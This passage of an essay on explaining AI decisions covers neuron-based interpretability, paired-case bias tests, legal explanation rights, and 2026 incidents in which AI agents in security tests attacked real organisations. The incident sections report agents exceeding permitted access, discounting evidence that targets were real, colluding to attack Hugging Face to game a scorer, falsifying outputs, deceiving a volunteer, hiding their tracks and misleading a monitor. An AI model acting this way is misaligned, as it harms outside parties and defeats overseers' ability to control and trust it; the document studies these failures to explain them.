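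In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons matter at once. They switched off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Near misses would be harder to rule out, such as a passage about a patient with heartburn when the neuron responds to chest pain. The error might also rise much more at the token where the model decides than it does on average across all text.

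According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the remaining 8 percent is still 320 of the 4,096 neurons available for each token. If that count is per layer, a 500-token set of notes involves 160,000 neuron activations in each layer. The post also reports tests of 23 open models, in which larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

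Identifying readable neurons answers part of Marr's third question. It gives a list of parts, but a decision depends on how the parts work together. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about features, which describe activations in isolation, and argues that explaining behaviour requires circuits. Neurons are already useful for more limited purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons help an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into a model. Neurons also detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples.

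### What behavioural tests contribute

Behavioural results can give researchers a hypothesis about what to look for among a model's many activations. Smolin and Wilder found that a single number for each patient predicted a capable model's answers to 16 questions about kidney disease. If the model computes such a number, researchers should be able to find activations that shift all 16 answers together when copied from one patient's case to another's. If copying them changes only the probabilities the model states, the number was a convenient summary of the decisions, and something else produces them.

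Behaviour can also rule out a mechanism before anyone examines the model's internals. When Yamin and colleagues added models' own stated probabilities to the prompt, the models deferred less often, so researchers needn't look for a mechanism that always applies the same set of costs to the stated probability. Failures of sufficiency also count against any account in which the model acts only on the probability it reports.

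Paired-case tests show which facts an account has to include, such as an applicant's religion in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. If researchers with access to the model could find its estimate of the risk of default, they could also test whether religion acts by changing that estimate. They would give the model one version of the application but replace the estimate with the one from the other version. If the difference in approvals disappeared, religion would be acting through the estimate. If it remained, religion would have to be affecting approvals in another way as well.

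Behavioural tests help mechanistic research most when they focus on cases where the candidate mechanisms would lead to different choices, such as that of the young man hit by a ball.

### Long reasoning and closed models

The diagnosis that Lindsey and colleagues traced happened in Claude's activations, before Claude had written any reasoning. A reasoning model might write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. An attribution graph covers only one token, so a full account would have to connect thousands of graphs.

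Written reasoning also makes swaps harder to interpret. Suppose the clinic's model writes "the risk is about 15 percent" early in its reasoning, and a researcher lowers the internal risk estimate just after that sentence. If the rest of the written reasoning stays fixed, the model can still use the 15 percent in the text, so an unchanged decision doesn't show that the internal estimate was irrelevant. If the model writes the rest afresh, its text may change by chance, so the researcher has to run the model many times with and without the change and compare how often each ends in a referral.

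One advantage of written reasoning is that anyone who can supply the text can edit it. For example, they can change "15 percent" to "2 percent" and let the model continue. This tests whether the decision depends on the written number, but not whether it depends on anything the model left unwritten.

Swaps inside a closed model need its developer's cooperation. Anthropic could trace Claude because it owns Claude, and the neuron studies with named models used ones that anyone can download. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders have no idea whether the neuron methods apply to commercial models with unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

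An outsider can still trace the computation in an open model, use the result to form a hypothesis about a closed one, and test that hypothesis on new cases. But similar models may decide differently, as QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did on loan applications despite sharing a base model. A circuit found in one might be missing from the other, and someone who could see only the outputs would have no direct way to check.

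## Explaining one particular decision after the event

A rejected loan applicant wants to know why the model refused that application, and someone investigating a break-in by an AI agent wants to know why the agent broke in on that occasion. Tests over many cases show a model's tendencies, but a real tendency may have made no difference in the case being investigated.

### From an average effect to one refusal

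Suppose a lender's model reads 1,000 applications that mention a majority religion and refuses 500. A paired-case test shows that it would have refused only 463 if the same applications had mentioned a minority religion. The effect is 3.7 percentage points, the size that Arcuschin and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4. If the model always answers the same text in the same way, and the change never turns an approval into a refusal, religion made the difference in 37 of the 500 refusals, or about 7 percent. An applicant whose debts are five times their income is probably among the 463 the model would have refused either way, but the average effect doesn't show which 37 refusals depended on religion.

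The average can also understate how many people the factor affected. If the change turned 60 refusals into approvals and 23 approvals into refusals, the net effect would still be 37, but 60 of the original refusals would have depended on religion.

The lender can learn more by re-running one refused application with the religion changed. Because the model's answers vary, the lender needs to run each version many times. Suppose the model refuses the original in 70 runs out of 100 and the edited version in 40. Religion clearly affects this applicant's chances, but the test can't establish whether it caused the refusal they received, because the model sometimes refuses the edited version too and might have refused them anyway.

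The counts can only place the answer within a range. Had the same 100 runs used the edited text, at least 30 of the 70 refusals would have become approvals, because the edited version produces only 40 refusals. At most 60 would have, because it produces only 60 approvals. The chance that religion made the difference to this refusal is therefore between 30/70 and 60/70, or 43 and 86 percent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this chance the probability of necessity. More runs would measure the 70 and the 40 more precisely, but wouldn't narrow the range.

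Changing one fact at a time can also miss the reasons altogether. If an applicant has heavy debts and no steady job, and either is enough for a refusal, changing just one still results in a refusal. The lender has to change both together to see that they matter.

To re-run the decision, the lender also needs a record of the exact text the model received and of its instructions and settings, as well as access to the same version of the model. If the supplier has replaced the model, the re-runs only show how the replacement behaves.

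### What the law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

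Re-running the model can supply that kind of information. A lender could truthfully report that the model approves the application in nearly every run if the debts are a third lower. But higher income or more formal wording might also reverse the refusal, so a lender that mentions only the debts is being selective. Stating the principles the model actually applied is much harder. A rule fitted to other decisions may not describe this one, and the model's own explanation may leave out what mattered. Even if researchers could describe the circuits involved, someone would still have to put that description into terms an applicant could understand.

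This right is in force as of December 2026, but it mainly covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court extended this to credit scores that another company relies on heavily. Companies can't refuse an explanation just by citing trade secrets. They have to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

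Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make using an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, when the decision seriously affects someone. That person can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Ordinary records can supply much of this explanation, including what the model received, what it recommended and whether an employee overruled it, but they don't show why the model made its recommendation.

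Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, however, EU legislators agreed to postpone the main rules for these high-risk systems until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the postponed rules to define which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful whether an applicant can rely on it yet.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has for decades required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

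A lender can meet that duty with a traditional scorecard, which gives points for each fact. One method in the official interpretation is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and report the largest shortfalls. A language model has no such points. The lender could fit a scorecard to the model's past decisions, but it would then be reporting the scorecard's reasons instead of the model's. If the applicant's religion changed the decision, a notice that listed only debts would be inaccurate and would hide unlawful discrimination. It is safer to use the language model to extract income and debts from the documents, and a simple formula to make the decision. The lender can then read the reasons from the formula, although it still has to check the extracted facts.

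### Anthropic revises its explanation

The most thorough public attempts to explain particular decisions by language models followed a series of security incidents in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic first explained the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence for this belief was Claude's written reasoning, which repeatedly referred to a simulation.

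In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a fuller assessment, which also disclosed a fourth incident. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had since studied the first three incidents by reading the written reasoning, stopping the record partway to ask the model questions, re-running the model from edited records, and examining its activations.

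Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. By biased reasoning it means interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and by recklessness it means pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. One is a fault in belief and the other in the weight given to harm, and a single action can't show which was responsible, so the re-runs matter:

| Model | Change to the record | Result of re-runs |
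|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | Acted outside the test about as often as before |
| | Plain statement that the system was real | Never continued by the original route |
| Internal research model | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| | Real company's name replaced with an invented one | Stopped in 0% |
| | Reasoning begins by stating that the target is real | Stopped in 100% |
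| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | Acted on the real target in 69% |
| | Record showing a long-established business | Acted in 67% |
| | Notice that access is not permitted | Acted in 23%, mostly just reading |
| | Operator's note forbidding access | Acted in 0% |

The re-runs suggest that Opus 4.7 was mistaken about whether it had permission. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged that the target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. Evidence that access was forbidden made a difference, but more evidence that the company was real did not. Anthropic still calls the behaviour reckless because the model almost never questioned whether it had permission.

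In the original incident, the internal research model recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack, but in 94.5 percent of re-runs it didn't stop within ten actions. Someone who read only the original record could wrongly conclude that the model stops when it recognises a real victim. If each set of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would have about a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the model would keep ignoring the evidence in the same runs, it might never stop in most of them. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

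### Did the models discount signs that their surroundings were real?

The main evidence for biased reasoning comes from Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result of its actions, without the surrounding context, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1 percent of its actions.

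These figures overstate the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original model's reasoning didn't address the issue in 27 percent of its actions. The original model had also read that it had no internet access, which was a good reason to doubt signs of the real internet. Suppose this made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each result was four times as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. After one result, the odds would still be 250 to 1 for a simulation, so dismissing that result would be reasonable. After five independent results the odds would be about even, and after ten they would be about 1,000 to 1 for the real internet. The results weren't fully independent, because one elaborate simulation could have produced them all, but a fair reasoner should still have become less confident that it was in a simulation.

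Claude Mythos 5 became more confident instead. When Anthropic cut the record off soon after the model decided to publish the package, up to 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. The figure fell to about 15 percent within the next 200 actions, and was near zero when the model published it. This is better evidence of bias than the comparison with the copies, because the model had read the same prompt before giving both the earlier and the later answers.

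The bias doesn't fully explain the actions, however. Adding signs of reality just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of re-runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. This suggests that it either gave little weight to possible harm or did not base its actions on the belief it stated. The plain statement that the system was real did stop the original plan, although in 22 percent of those re-runs the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out. A model would behave this way if it proceeded unless it was nearly certain of doing harm, or if it responded to explicit statements rather than to its own estimate of the risk.

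Another experiment suggests a simpler cause. Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. Claude stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Claude may therefore have continued partly because its recent turns were already going in that direction. Anthropic suspects that this tendency contributed to the biased reasoning. If so, some of the arguments for a simulation may not have caused the actions they accompanied.

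The evidence from inside the model is weaker. Anthropic used a tool that describes the model's activations in ordinary language. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation, the descriptions contained signs that the surroundings were real. The tool's descriptions can be false, and the model may not have used the information even if it was present. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, but weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state.

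For the research model, the comparison with isolated copies is fairer, because Anthropic used only the period when the model was investigating whether the internet was real. The copies judged 66 percent of the evidence to favour a real system, compared with 31 percent in the original reasoning. The model's later admissions of bias are weaker evidence. It at least partly conceded bias in every reply, but in the published example the question already included the claim that the model was explaining away inconvenient results.

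The conclusion that the models discounted evidence in their reasoning is therefore well supported. It is less certain that this discounting caused the intrusions, or that the models privately knew better. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors. The monitor flagged about 50 percent of the model's actions when it could not read the reasoning, but only about 1 percent when it could, because the model's claims about a simulation led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed.

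Anthropic also looked for what in training had caused the bias and found no single cause. A version of Mythos 5 trained on more exercises in respecting boundaries averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This comparison helps explain why the model had the bias, but not why it acted on it in a particular run.

### Motives among hundreds of agents

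METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined a larger incident at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate found a way to exchange messages during a security test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's early account, the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded instead that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents' tasks were impossible to solve as intended. The agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their records to see how they had obtained the codes.

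The investigators had about 1,300 records with the full written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model, an internal prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated it, so they couldn't test whether a different prompt, or a way to abandon an impossible task, would have changed the decision. Anthropic ran such tests on its research model. When Anthropic gave the model permission to give up after its target had disappeared, the model gave up in every re-run.

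METR had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The labellers marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When they had to choose one primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail, and notes that the two motives were often hard to separate.

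The labels also depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the analysis. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of this model, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. About 7 percent of the records contained outputs the agents had falsified, although the examples METR found were small, obvious tests. METR calls its answers preliminary.

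The agents' actions give some support to their stated motives. They worked hard to disguise how they had obtained the codes, which makes sense if they believed a scorer would check. Some also risked or ended their own chances of success to gather information for others, and wrote that this would help their peers. But these agents often thought they had already spoiled their own chances, and other agents sometimes pressed them to volunteer. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some settings. We can't tell from the records how much each of these factors mattered.

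METR is more confident that the agents knew the attack was outside their task, because many wrote that it was. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. This shows what the agent wrote before acting, but it doesn't establish that the agent would have stopped if its peers had not joined in.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* drew on METR's assessment for its own analysis, so agreement between the two is not fully independent confirmation.

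### The AISI incident

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code, but the volunteer refused.

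AISI scanned the records automatically and had experts read them. It concluded that the agents were trying to complete their assigned task, and identified several conditions that contributed to their behaviour. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI lists five possible factors in its technical report and notes that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

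Unauthorised actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are clearer evidence of each model's tendency to take such actions than of its reasons for taking them. Comparing the two models also needs care because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

AISI says its analysis so far is mixed, and it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. When someone publicly challenged the harmful code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It might have done this because it thought it was deceiving a real person, or because it thought the reviewer was a character in the exercise. Re-running the agent from that moment, with clear evidence that the reviewer was real, would show whether that belief affected what it did.
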